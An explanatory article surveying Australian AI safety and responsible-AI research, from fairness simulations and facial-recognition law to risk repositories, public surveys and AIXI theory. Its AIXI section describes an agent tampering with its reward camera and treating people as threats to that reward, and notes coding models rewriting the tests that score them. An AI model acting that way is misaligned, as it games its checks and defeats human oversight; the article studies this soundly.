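# AI safety and responsible AI research in Australia

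## 2019 to 2022: institutes for ethical and responsible AI

A small number of nonprofit institutes, university groups and government scientists research AI safety and responsible AI in Australia. Several of them began between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and they first worked on ethical questions: whether a company's software treats its customers fairly, who is accountable for its mistakes, and what the law requires. Australia had no AI statute at the time and still has none. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes how the country has relied on older laws that apply to any technology and on voluntary guidance, starting with the federal government's AI Ethics Principles of 2019. The eight principles include fairness, privacy and contestability.

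Responsible AI, AI safety and alignment are overlapping terms. Responsible AI means building and using AI so that it is fair, accountable, transparent and lawful, through practices an organisation can follow. For example, an electricity retailer might check whether its scoring model turns away Aboriginal applicants. AI safety is the study of how AI systems cause serious harm, through accidents, misuse or pursuit of the wrong goals, and how to prevent it. For example, Gradient Institute in Sydney received a donation for a PhD student's three-month project on the misuse of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, according to Scoop's *Gradient Institute Receives Donation From Cadent For AI Safety Research* (2023). Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. Engineers have an alignment problem if they want a news feed to inform people but train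 it to maximise clicks.

### Gradient Institute and the simulated electricity retailer

The insurer IAG, the University of Sydney and Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency CSIRO, announced Gradient Institute in December 2018 (University of Sydney, *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware artificial intelligence*, 2018). It started work in 2019 as an independent nonprofit. BiotechDispatch reported in *Organisations unite to research 'ethical' AI* that Bill Simpson-Young left Data61 to run it and that Tiberio Caetano, chief scientist at the IAG subsidiary Ambiata, took charge of research. IAG and the university are its foundation members. According to Gradient Institute's *2025 Impact Report*, IAG's grants underpin the institute's ability to do research independently.

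That arrangement creates some tension, because an insurer's business depends on predicting which customers will cost it money. In CSIRO's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware Artificial Intelligence*, an IAG executive said the company hoped to be an early adopter of the institute's tools. But outsiders can check at least the work described next, because the institute published the code.

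*Using artificial intelligence to make decisions* (Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional electricity retailer that uses AI to choose which applicants get a competitively priced contract. Gradient did the technical work, in partnership with the Australian Human Rights Commission, two consumer organisations and Data61. Edward Santow, then Human Rights Commissioner, was a co-author. The team used simulated customers partly to protect privacy and partly because real data tend to contain several biases at once, whereas a simulation lets researchers introduce them one at a time.

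The retailer's model is a logistic regression, a standard tool for yes-or-no predictions, usually trained on 10,000 past customers labeled as profitable or not. For each applicant, the model multiplies features such as income by learned weights and adds the results to get a score z, which it converts into a probability of being profitable, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If p exceeds a threshold, the applicant gets the offer.

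The team then compared groups on three measures of fairness:

- Selection parity holds if the same share of each group gets an offer.
- Equal opportunity holds if the same share of each group's *suitable* applicants, those who would in fact be profitable, gets an offer.
- Precision parity holds if, among the people who get an offer, the same share of each group turns out to be suitable.

These measures can conflict. Suppose 60 of every 100 applicants from one group are suitable, compared with 40 of every 100 from another, and the model makes no mistakes. It meets the equal opportunity and precision measures but fails selection parity, because the first group gets 60 offers and the second gets 40. To raise the second group's offers to 60, the company would have to accept 20 unsuitable people, which would lower precision for that group from 100% to 67%.

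In the first of the five scenarios, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people get fewer offers because their average incomes are lower, a difference that the data record and the model learns correctly. In the other four scenarios, the data or the model is flawed.

| How the bias enters | Group worse off | Correction | Accuracy for that group | Accuracy for the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
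| Real income inequality | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | Lower the group's threshold | 0.87 → 0.79 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| Outdated records | Women | Retrain on current data | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| Prejudiced call-centre staff distort the labels | South-east Asian Australians | Remove the bias from the labels | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.94 → 0.94 |
| Too few examples | Under-25s | Collect 900 more records | 0.87 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.95 |
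| Model cannot see age | Under-25s | Restore age as a feature | 0.91 → 0.94 | 0.85 → 0.86 |

Only the first correction reduces accuracy, by eight percentage points, because the company deliberately departs from an accurate forecast to offset an inequality that exists outside the company. It also takes on customers who cannot pay, and Lattimore and colleagues expect that it would have to cancel some of their debts. In the other four cases, fairness and accuracy improve together, but there are other drawbacks, such as the expense of gathering more records and the loss of privacy for the people in them.

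Two of the results show that deleting sensitive data such as sex or age, a common precaution, does not always prevent bias. When the team removed sex from the outdated data, the model relied more on browsing history, which correlates with sex, and gave lower ratings to people who visited websites popular with women. The gap shrank but did not close. In the last scenario, removing age and all data that indicated it created the bias, because income predicts profitability well for older customers and poorly for younger ones.

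The call-centre case is probably the most worrying for an auditor. Staff refuse payment extensions to customers with south-east Asian names or accents, who then run up late fees and are recorded as unprofitable. Equal opportunity and precision differ by only 1% between the groups because the test data has the same corrupted labels as the training data. Selection parity does suggest a problem, but it would do so even if the groups really did differ.

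This shows how bias can arise and what a correction does under assumptions the researchers chose, but not how often any of the five happens in actual Australian companies. The team did not determine which of the outcomes would be unlawful, but warned that each carried a risk of breaching discrimination law.

### Humanising Machine Intelligence and the argument from power

Even if the retailer finds the fairest possible threshold, one can still ask what entitles it to set the terms on which people get electricity. Philosophers at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra studied such questions, and in August 2019 the university launched a project called Humanising Machine Intelligence. The ANU School of Philosophy announced it as a project combining computer science, philosophy and the social sciences, led by the philosopher Seth Lazar, with his colleagues Katie Steele and Colin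 Klein taking part.

By 2023 the computer scientist Lexing Xie directed the project, which had more than 40 academics and doctoral students, according to Safe and Responsible AI's *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023). Their work reflected their mix of disciplines. One team analysed over 100,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, to map everyday moral dilemmas and measure how much readers disagree about them. Another built Smallset Timeline, a tool that draws a "cartoon strip" of the changes an analyst makes to a data set before training a model on it. Lazar went on to lead ANU's MINT Lab, which moved towards research on language models and AI agents.

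Lazar (2024) made a fuller case for treating automation as a question of political power in *Automatic Authorities*, a book chapter that reworked an earlier handbook essay of his.

1. A has power over B when A can significantly affect B's interests, options, or beliefs and desires, and B cannot do the same to A.
2. People now use automated systems to do exactly this. Governments allocate visas and courts inform bail decisions with them, employers monitor staff, and platforms decide whose speech travels. Lazar calls such systems "Automatic Authorities".
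3. Automation makes the power greater in degree, in scope (how much of a life it touches) and in concentration. No single person used to influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions, but the head of the company that sells a risk-scoring program can.
4. Power of some over others is open to objection whatever its purpose. It may limit individual freedom, it sets up a hierarchy between people who are supposed to be equals, and it takes decisions about shared life away from the people who share it.
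5. Good results can outweigh these objections but cannot remove them. For that, the holder of power must also use it in the right way, with consistency, explanations and a route of appeal, and must be the right person to hold it.
6. So whoever deploys such a system owes an answer to three questions: what it is for, how it operates, and who is in charge.

Lazar's best example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps that logged encounters could work properly only by using a Bluetooth protocol from Apple and Google. The companies chose to keep the data on people's phones, which protected privacy but prevented health authorities from combining the data with manual tracing. That may have been the right balance, but Lazar objects that the companies made a decision that belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

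Lazar himself raises the objection that it doesn't matter who runs a system if it leaves the worst-off as well off as they can be, or produces the most benefit for the least harm. He replies with the fourth premise, that a benevolent master is still a master. People who value equal standing for its own sake will accept this reply, but those who value it because unequal power usually ends in abuse will say that the reply restates the disagreement, and that without abuse there is no problem. The contact-tracing case appeals to intuition and will do little to persuade the second group.

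Lazar argues that the more important an institution is in people's lives, the more its authority should come from them. This is also difficult in practice, because the users of a search engine are spread over most of the world's countries and have no common assembly. The argument is still useful for seeing what the Gradient simulation leaves out. All three of its fairness measures concern who gets an offer, and none tests whether applicants can learn why they were refused or contest the decision.

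### CSIRO's engineering patterns

Software engineers at CSIRO started from the complaint that developers given a list of ethical principles still do not know what to build. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* that principles without guidance on practice leave people with "nothing much beyond truisms". Technical research had concentrated on the few principles that suit mathematical treatment, such as privacy and fairness, and on the algorithm alone, although problems can arise anywhere in the system around it.

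Qinghua Lu, Liming Zhu and their co-authors borrowed the design pattern from their own field, software engineering. A design pattern is a reusable answer to a recurring problem, written up in a fixed format: context, problem, solution, benefits, drawbacks, related patterns and known uses. To find candidates, they searched the literature up to July 2022, using Australia's eight ethics principles as a source of search terms. They kept 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other practitioners, and discarded anything that only discussed principles or only proposed an algorithm.

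*Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023) reports that the resulting catalogue has 63 patterns: 24 for governance, 17 for the development process and 22 for the product itself. One product pattern, the "federated learner", trains a model across many separate data holders without pooling their raw data. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (2022) links the product patterns to the states that a running system passes through, to show architects where each one belongs. Some patterns depend on others. For example, a company policy of keeping a bill of materials, a list of the components in its software, needs a registry in the product to hold the list.

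The regulatory sandbox, a governance pattern, illustrates the format. The context is a new product that nobody has tried on real customers, such as a start-up's AI adviser on retirement savings. The problem is that the ordinary rules may keep it off the market until it has evidence that only a trial could supply. Under the pattern, the regulator relaxes some requirements for a limited time and a small number of customers, but keeps safeguards in place. Known uses include a sandbox for financial services that the Australian Government set up and one for personal data at the UK privacy regulator. The start-up gets to market sooner and can test its ethical design on real people. However, applying may cost extra, and a product that behaves well in a small trial may not do so at scale or in a different setting.

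This is much more useful than "AI should be reliable and safe", but the evidence behind a pattern is only that someone has proposed or adopted it. Lu and colleagues selected sources because they described a solution, and did not require proof that the solution had reduced harm. A "known use" shows that a practice is feasible but not that it works, and a firm could adopt dozens of these patterns without learning whether its customers are better off.

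Lu and Zhu continued this line of work in *Engineering AI Systems*, a 2025 textbook written with Len Bass and Ingo Weber. Lu now leads CSIRO's Software Systems Research Group and, in *Software Systems Research Group*, puts its size at about 40 full-time scientists and engineers in five teams, which is large for this field in Australia. The group has added a bank of more than 300 questions for assessing an AI system's risks and over 100 metrics for measuring them. It has also begun to catalogue patterns for AI agents, which plan and act with limited supervision.

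CSIRO and Adelaide University also have a joint centre, the Responsible AI Research Centre, in partnership with the South Australian Government. The centre lists four research themes: tracing and detecting AI-generated content, AI that acts safely in the physical world, evaluation, and models of cause and effect. Lu and Dino Sejdinovic are the named researchers for evaluation, which includes building systems that recognise when they know too little and ask a human.

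### The Human Technology Institute and a law for facial recognition

Companies may ignore principles, patterns and philosophical arguments. The Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) has complained that the attention to AI ethics came at the expense of the more basic question of what the law requires. Santow became a co-director of HTI after his term as Human Rights Commissioner, alongside Nicholas Davis, formerly of the World Economic Forum.

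The Human Technology Institute chose facial recognition as a test case. In 2021 Australia's privacy commissioner found that the federal police and Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches, had broken privacy law. However, the institute's *Avoiding surveillance society* (2022) describes such enforcement as rare. Santow called the gaps in the law "a kind of regulatory market failure" (UTS, 2022).

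*Facial Recognition Technology* (Davis, Perry and Santow, 2022) sets out a model law, an outline of a bill for Parliament to draft and pass, that would cover both companies and government. Anyone who develops or deploys a facial recognition system would first have to complete an impact assessment and rate the risk to human rights as base-level, elevated or high. The rating would depend on what the system does, where it operates, how accurate it is, what decisions follow from its output, and whether the people it scans have freely consented. Each higher tier would add duties. High-risk systems would be illegal unless the regulator authorises them, they serve genuine research, or they fall under separate rules for police and security agencies, which include a "face warrant".

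A hardware chain might use cameras to compare every shopper with a list of people it has banned. Identifying strangers in a crowd is more intrusive than confirming that the person holding a phone is its owner, who chose to enrol her face and loses only a few seconds if the system makes an error. The chain's system also operates in a place people visit for ordinary errands. If it scans 10,000 shoppers a day and falsely matches one in a thousand, it flags ten innocent people daily, and a guard may eject them. A sign at the door is a weak form of consent. Given these factors, the chain would struggle to defend a base-level rating, and if the correct rating is "high", it would have to persuade the regulator or switch the cameras off.

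The weak point is that the chain rates itself. Davis and colleagues' remedy is publicity: the chain must register and publish its assessment, and the regulator or any member of the public can challenge it. That works only if the regulator has the staff to look, and so they also asked for more resources for the privacy commissioner's office, their preferred candidate. (UTS acknowledges in the report a donation from Microsoft to its program on responsible technology.)

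Under the proposal, the federal Attorney-General would introduce a facial recognition bill, appoint the regulator, harmonise state and territory law and set up a taskforce. The proposal has not become law. The Human Technology Institute later sent it to a South Australian parliamentary committee, as listed in the institute's *Our recent policy submissions*. The five AI consumer safety priorities that the federal government published in July 2026 did not include a facial recognition law.

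HTI has worked on how companies govern their use of AI. Its research found that two-thirds of Australian organisations were using AI or actively planning to. In 2024, HTI and the Australian Institute of Company Directors published a guide for board members.

The Human Technology Institute has pressed for reform of particular laws and for money to enforce them. In December 2025 the government rejected a standalone AI act (AAP, *Transformative national ai plan set to be released*). Davis welcomed the accompanying National AI Plan and named privacy reform as the urgent next step, while Santow asked how the government would support its regulators (Human Technology Institute, *Australia's National AI Plan*, 2025). The institute had already opposed a Productivity Commission proposal for an "alternative compliance" route through privacy law, calling it untested and likely to weaken protection (Human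 Technology Institute, 2025).

Some months later, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, defended the government's choice in his *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption*. He argued that a single AI authority would duplicate existing agencies or relieve them of responsibility, and that a single act could be out of date as soon as it passed.

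That position soon changed. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, with legislation to follow in early 2027, and by November he had proposed AI safety mandates. The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) carried academic comment on the mandates. In June 2026 HTI warned a Senate committee about a bill to automate decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians. It said the scope of the automation was unprecedented and asked for human oversight and a meaningful right of review. It compared the bill to Robodebt, the automated scheme that had raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. A month later the government listed a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies among its priorities, along with the next round of privacy reform.

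## 2023 to 2025: a catalogue of AI risks, public surveys and advice to governments

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, governments and companies began to worry about many AI risks beyond the unfair treatment of customers. Researchers published dozens of lists of risks, ranging from rude chatbots to engineered pandemics, but the lists did not match. Two authors could use "privacy" for different harms, and an auditor who checked a system against one list could miss most of the risks on another. A team from the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out to combine the lists.

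### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is largely Australian work, despite its name. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) described the first version, a public database of risks with two schemes for sorting them. Peter Slattery, Alexander Saeri and Emily Grundy worked at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the foundations of progress in computing, and at Ready Research, which also helped run a Queensland survey described below. Michael Noetel belonged to Ready Research and to the University of Queensland's School of Psychology, where Jess Graham also worked. Saeri now directs the wider project. He has a doctorate in social psychology from the University of Queensland and holds posts there and at MIT.

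In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic articles, and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. They left out classifications that covered only one country, industry or type of risk. The searches and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 records. Two people then screened titles and abstracts using ASReview, a program that used their decisions to rank the remaining records by likely relevance.

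The team already considered four papers essential, and the program's first model ranked one of them several thousand places down the queue. The team switched to another model, which brought the paper up within two records. They screened 7,945 records, left the other 9,343 unread, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Of those, 21 came from the search, 13 from following citations and 9 from experts, so a keyword search alone would have missed just over half the collection.

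The researchers copied each risk into a spreadsheet with its page number, and kept to the original author's description. To sort the risks, they tried an existing scheme on a sample, changed the categories where risks did not fit, and repeated this until the categories needed no more changes. They did this twice, because some authors classify risks by how they come about and others by the harm that results.

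The causal taxonomy, which started from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, has three variables:

- Entity: does a human or an AI system make the decision or take the action that causes the risk?
- Intent: is the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- Timing: does the risk occur before or after deployment?

Each variable also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases.

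The domain taxonomy started from a DeepMind scheme for language models. It has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The last was added because the DeepMind scheme did not cover AI systems that pursue their own goals or break down. The 2024 version divided the seven domains into 23 subdomains.

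Suppose a source describes a campaign worker who uses a language model to write fake news. The causal code is human, intentional, post-deployment, because a person makes the decision, he wants to deceive, and the model is already on the market. The domain is malicious actors and misuse, and the subdomain is "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". Coders may choose only one subdomain, and they don't choose the main one under misinformation because it covers falsehoods that a system produces inadvertently. If a chatbot makes up the same story in reply to an innocent question, the code is AI, unintentional, post-deployment, and the subdomain is "false or misleading information".

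Coders followed the wording of the source rather than their own view of who was to blame. If an author wrote that "the model generates" stereotypes, coders recorded AI as the cause, even if the author would hold the developers responsible. In the April 2025 revision, 70% of the entries on unfair discrimination list AI as the cause. Yet in Gradient Institute's simulation of an electricity retailer, the bias came from causes such as prejudiced call-centre staff and outdated records. The 70% figure therefore describes how people write about discrimination and is poor evidence about its causes. One person extracted each risk and one person coded it, so there is also no measure of how often two coders would disagree.

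The 2024 version contained 777 risks. On average, a document covered 34% of the 23 subdomains, and the fullest covered 70%. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the documents, races between AI developers in 12%, and the welfare of AI systems in 2%. A company that picked one of these documents as its checklist would typically overlook about two-thirds of the categories. (Some of the authors never meant to write a checklist, and examined one or two domains in depth.)

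The team has kept adding to the database. The journal version, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. As the database grew, the share of risks caused by AI fell from 51% in 2024 to 41% in April 2025, while the share caused by humans rose from 34% to 39%. The April 2025 revision also added a 24th subdomain for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI agents collude, come into conflict or trigger one another's failures. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the December 2025 additions included frameworks on robots, AI systems that do scientific research, and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time).

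People use the repository. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* reports more than 370,000 website users and 360 citations. It also quotes the head of AI at Credo AI, an American company, who credits the repository as a foundation for the company's framework of controls. The figures are the project's own, and they measure attention rather than any reduction in harm.

The number of entries also does not measure how likely or severe a risk is, since an author who splits one hazard into ten lines adds ten entries. Environmental harm and attacks on AI systems each appeared in 32% of the 2024 documents, but attacks account for 7% of the entries and environmental harm for 2%. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the database does not show impact or likelihood, and they suggested expert ratings as one way to set priorities.

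### Asking experts which risks are worst

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues collected ratings of AI risks from 272 experts in 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design.

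Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

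These are the five risks that the experts rated most severe under business as usual, next to their share of the 2024 database:

| Risk | Share of entries, 2024 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 5% | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 4% | 18.0% | 11% |
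| False information | 5% | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Competitive dynamics, meaning races in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead, make up about 1% of the entries but tie for the highest severity. So the number of entries is a bad guide to what experts fear. Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Five stayed above 10% even with pragmatic efforts: three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

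The team did not ask about the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen by 2030. Combining the estimates for the 18 risks as if they were independent would be misleading, because a 10% chance of each would become about an 85% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9^18) even though the categories overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

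Even individually, the percentages need some caution. The definition of catastrophe treats US$100 billion in losses as equivalent to a million deaths, but a 10% chance of those losses is far less startling than a 10% chance of that many deaths. The pilot study had set the financial threshold at US$10 billion, and the team raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The experts may also be unusually worried. Some nominated themselves, only 20% of the 826 whose invitations the team could track took part, and everyone rated their own field. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although for a much worse event, such as 800 million deaths.

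The order of the top five means little, because their average severity ranges only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The experts agreed more about who should act. They rated the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, as the most responsible, and AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work.

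The MIT AI Risk Initiative has built other datasets around the same categories. One classifies reported incidents by cause and severity, another collects measures for reducing risks, and a third matches laws, policies and standards to the risks they address. Researchers may eventually be able to use the incident data to check the experts' judgments, at least for harms that have already happened and been reported.

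### The University of Queensland surveys

Several of the same researchers also surveyed 1,141 Australian adults between 18 January and 5 February 2024, using a commercial online panel with quotas for gender, age and state. They adjusted the answers with multilevel regression and poststratification, a method that estimates how opinion varies with sex, age, education and state, then weights each type of person by their number in the 2021 census. If the sample contains few older Tasmanian women, the model estimates their views partly from those of older women elsewhere and other Tasmanians.

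Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) reported in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* that four in five people ranked preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. About nine in ten wanted a national regulator, and about a third thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Even so, about four in ten supported the development of AI, while three in ten opposed it.

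The team surveyed 933 Australians in 2025. Noetel (2026) reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety. When asked to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. Four in five would accept a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

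The headline figure of 4,000 comes from a comparison with commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. In the survey, 94% of people expected AI to be at least as safe. A risk 4,000 times as high would mean 600,000 deaths a year, which Noetel compares to five airliner crashes a day. AI is not killing people at that rate. The figure appears to be an expected value, which converts a small chance of an enormous disaster by 2100 into a yearly average. The calculation is legitimate but depends entirely on the forecasts, and Noetel gives a range of 2% to 12% from forecasters alone. People who want aviation standards probably don't have such an average in mind, and may be thinking of inspections and licences instead.

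The question about delay has a similar problem. It asks respondents to assume that waiting ten years is certain to cut the risk by 90%, which no government can promise. The answers show that people care about catastrophic risk when they accept that premise, but not how much economic growth they would give up for an uncertain benefit.

Other polls show how much the results depend on the wording of the question. Lyons-Jones of the Lowy Institute, a think tank, reports that 64% of Australians say the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, up 12 points since 2024. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) put the figure at 46%. In the Lowy poll, 98% of people chose one side or the other, and a question that made it easier to answer "about equal" or "unsure" would probably produce a lower figure. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more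 problems than it solves* (2025) found that 25% see a risk of human extinction from AI within 20 years. The share was a third in the 2024 Queensland survey, but that question covered 50 years.

How pollsters recruit people also matters. Volunteers on a commercial panel may feel differently about technology from others of the same age, sex and education, and census weights cannot correct for that. The Lowy Institute's *2025 Report* (2025) uses what it describes as Australia's only probability-based online panel, which recruits by random sampling. The Queensland researchers argue publicly for regulation and took money for the 2024 survey from a fund linked to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI catastrophe, so their views may have influenced their findings. But Lowy and Roy Morgan also found a worried majority, which makes the direction of opinion fairly secure, though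 not the exact percentages.

### Advice to governments

Before the federal election of May 2025, a campaign group called Australians for AI Safety published a scorecard showing whether the parties would back an AI Safety Institute and an AI act (EIN Presswire, *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The Greens got a tick, while Labor and the Liberal-National Coalition got question marks. Labor won the election, then announced an institute in November 2025 and rejected a standalone act in December.

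The Australian AI Safety Institute is a federal body that tests AI models and advises regulators. The government gave it $30 million over four years. Gradient Institute had been asking for such a body since July 2023. By its own account, it made four formal submissions, to the Treasury, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the Productivity Commission. It also wrote a paper with Good Ancestors Policy, an advocacy organisation, and the two presented their case to the department in Canberra.

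Gradient Institute says that the new body's scope is close to what it had proposed and that it "helped make the case", though it also credits many other organisations. The dates are consistent with Gradient having had some influence, but they fit other explanations equally well, so it is hard to tell what would have happened without it. Britain, the United States and South Korea already had similar institutes, and a government that wanted to work with them had reason to set one up regardless of the submissions it received.

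In July 2025 the National AI Centre, part of the industry department, hired Gradient Institute to help write the Guidance for AI Adoption, which the government released that October. The guidance gives businesses practical advice and sets out six essential practices for governing AI. It comes with a template for a company's AI policy, a tool for screening proposed uses of AI, and a template for a register of the company's AI systems. Some of the templates grew out of work with charities that Google's philanthropic arm had funded.

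Gradient Institute says that the guidance is now the official advice on the government's business website and that vocational colleges teach it. The institute also says it shaped 80% of the federal government's AI guides for industry, but "shaped" could mean anything from writing a guide to commenting on a draft. As with CSIRO's engineering patterns, uptake does not show that customers are better off.

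Australians have also contributed to two international documents. The International AI Safety Report synthesises research on the risks of general-purpose AI. Gradient Institute reviewed several full drafts of the February 2026 edition and particular technical parts, and describes itself as the only Australian technical civil society organisation that the report acknowledges. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that the 2025 and 2026 editions cite its work. The repository in turn counts the 2025 edition among its sources, so a risk can gain an entry in the repository without new evidence for it.

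The other document is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In 2025, Gradient staff took part in two of the code's working groups, on risk assessment and technical ways to reduce risk. The institute says it helped to shape the code, but does not identify any provision that changed as a result.

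## Alignment research with partners overseas

Researchers at Australian universities have worked on alignment in three different ways. Marcus Hutter's group at ANU defined an ideal agent and proved theorems about it. Daniel Murfet at the University of Melbourne applied geometry to neural networks, and Seth Lazar's MINT Lab at ANU tested whether language models can identify what matters morally. Hutter, Murfet and Lazar have all since taken jobs with overseas organisations.

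### AIXI and reward tampering

Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 and set it out at length in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), a year before he joined ANU. AIXI is a definition of an agent that maximises its expected reward over every environment a computer could simulate. Nobody can run it, because it would need unlimited computation. At each step the agent takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r, which is just a number. It chooses its action at step k as follows, where m is the last step:

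`aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))`

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program for a universal computer U and represents one hypothesis about how the world works. The last sum covers every program that would print exactly this history of observations and rewards when given the agent's actions. A program of ℓ bits gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight and simple hypotheses dominate. The square brackets contain the sum of the rewards from now to the end. The alternating "max" and "Σ" mean that the agent plans to act as well as it can at every later step and averages over the observations and rewards it might receive.

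The designers' wishes enter this formula only through r. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne explained the danger with a small example in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera reads. The agent can tell them apart by holding a card marked "1" in front of the lens.

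An invented example shows why the agent would try the card. Suppose 1,000 steps remain and honest work earns 0.7 per step, or 700 in total. Trying the card takes one step and loses 0.1 of reward if the box hypothesis is right. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can leave the card there and collect 1,000. The test is worthwhile if the odds on the camera hypothesis are better than 0.1 to 300, or 1 in 3,000. Under AIXI's weights, that holds unless the camera program is longer than the box program by at least 12 bits, a very small difference. Once the card works, a person who might take it away becomes a threat to future reward. Cohen and colleagues concluded that, if their assumptions hold, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would probably cause a catastrophe.

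The argument holds for AIXI, more or less by definition, but it is unclear whether it applies to the systems companies train. The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward in ordinary training is a signal that strengthens whatever computation came before it. A network trained this way need not end up predicting reward and planning to get more of it. A deployed chatbot usually receives no reward. However, researchers have repeatedly caught coding models rewriting the tests that score them. This is a form of tampering, but much less extreme than seizing the reward channel and defending it against people.

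Hutter's students also found a weakness in AIXI. The length of a program depends on the choice of U, and Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a bad choice can do permanent damage. One such choice gives heavy weight to a world where departing from a fixed routine means zero reward forever. The agent sticks to the routine, so it never finds out that it isn't in that world. The 12 bits in the example above also depend on U.

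The same researchers proposed remedies. Tom Everitt, Hutter and colleagues showed in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that an agent has no incentive to rewrite its reward function if it judges every possible future by its current one. The agent could still feed that function false information, for example by putting a card in front of the camera. Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed a pessimistic agent, which considers the worst of its plausible world models and asks a human mentor when the worst case looks bad. As with AIXI, researchers have proved theorems about this agent but have no practical way to run it at scale.

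Hutter joined DeepMind in 2019 and kept an honorary professorship at ANU. Cohen earned a doctorate at Oxford and then took a research post in Berkeley, California. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Everitt among the safety researchers at Google DeepMind and Leike as the head of Anthropic's Scalable Alignment team. The ANU group has probably influenced today's AI companies more through these people than through AIXI.

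### Singular learning theory and Timaeus

Unlike AIXI, whose behaviour follows from a formula, a neural network learns its behaviour in training, and two networks with the same score on the training data may act differently on new data. Murfet, then a pure mathematician at the University of Melbourne, thought singular learning theory could help explain which of the possible solutions training produces. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe had developed the theory for statistical models in which many different parameter settings give the same output, and neural networks are an extreme case. Murfet became head of research at Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies the theory to alignment.

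The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible settings of the weights. It prefers regions with a low free energy F:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss (error) at the best point in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the set of nearly-best weights shrinks as the tolerated error ε falls. If that set shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, a small λ means a broad, flat valley. A region can therefore be favoured because it fits the data well or because it is broad.

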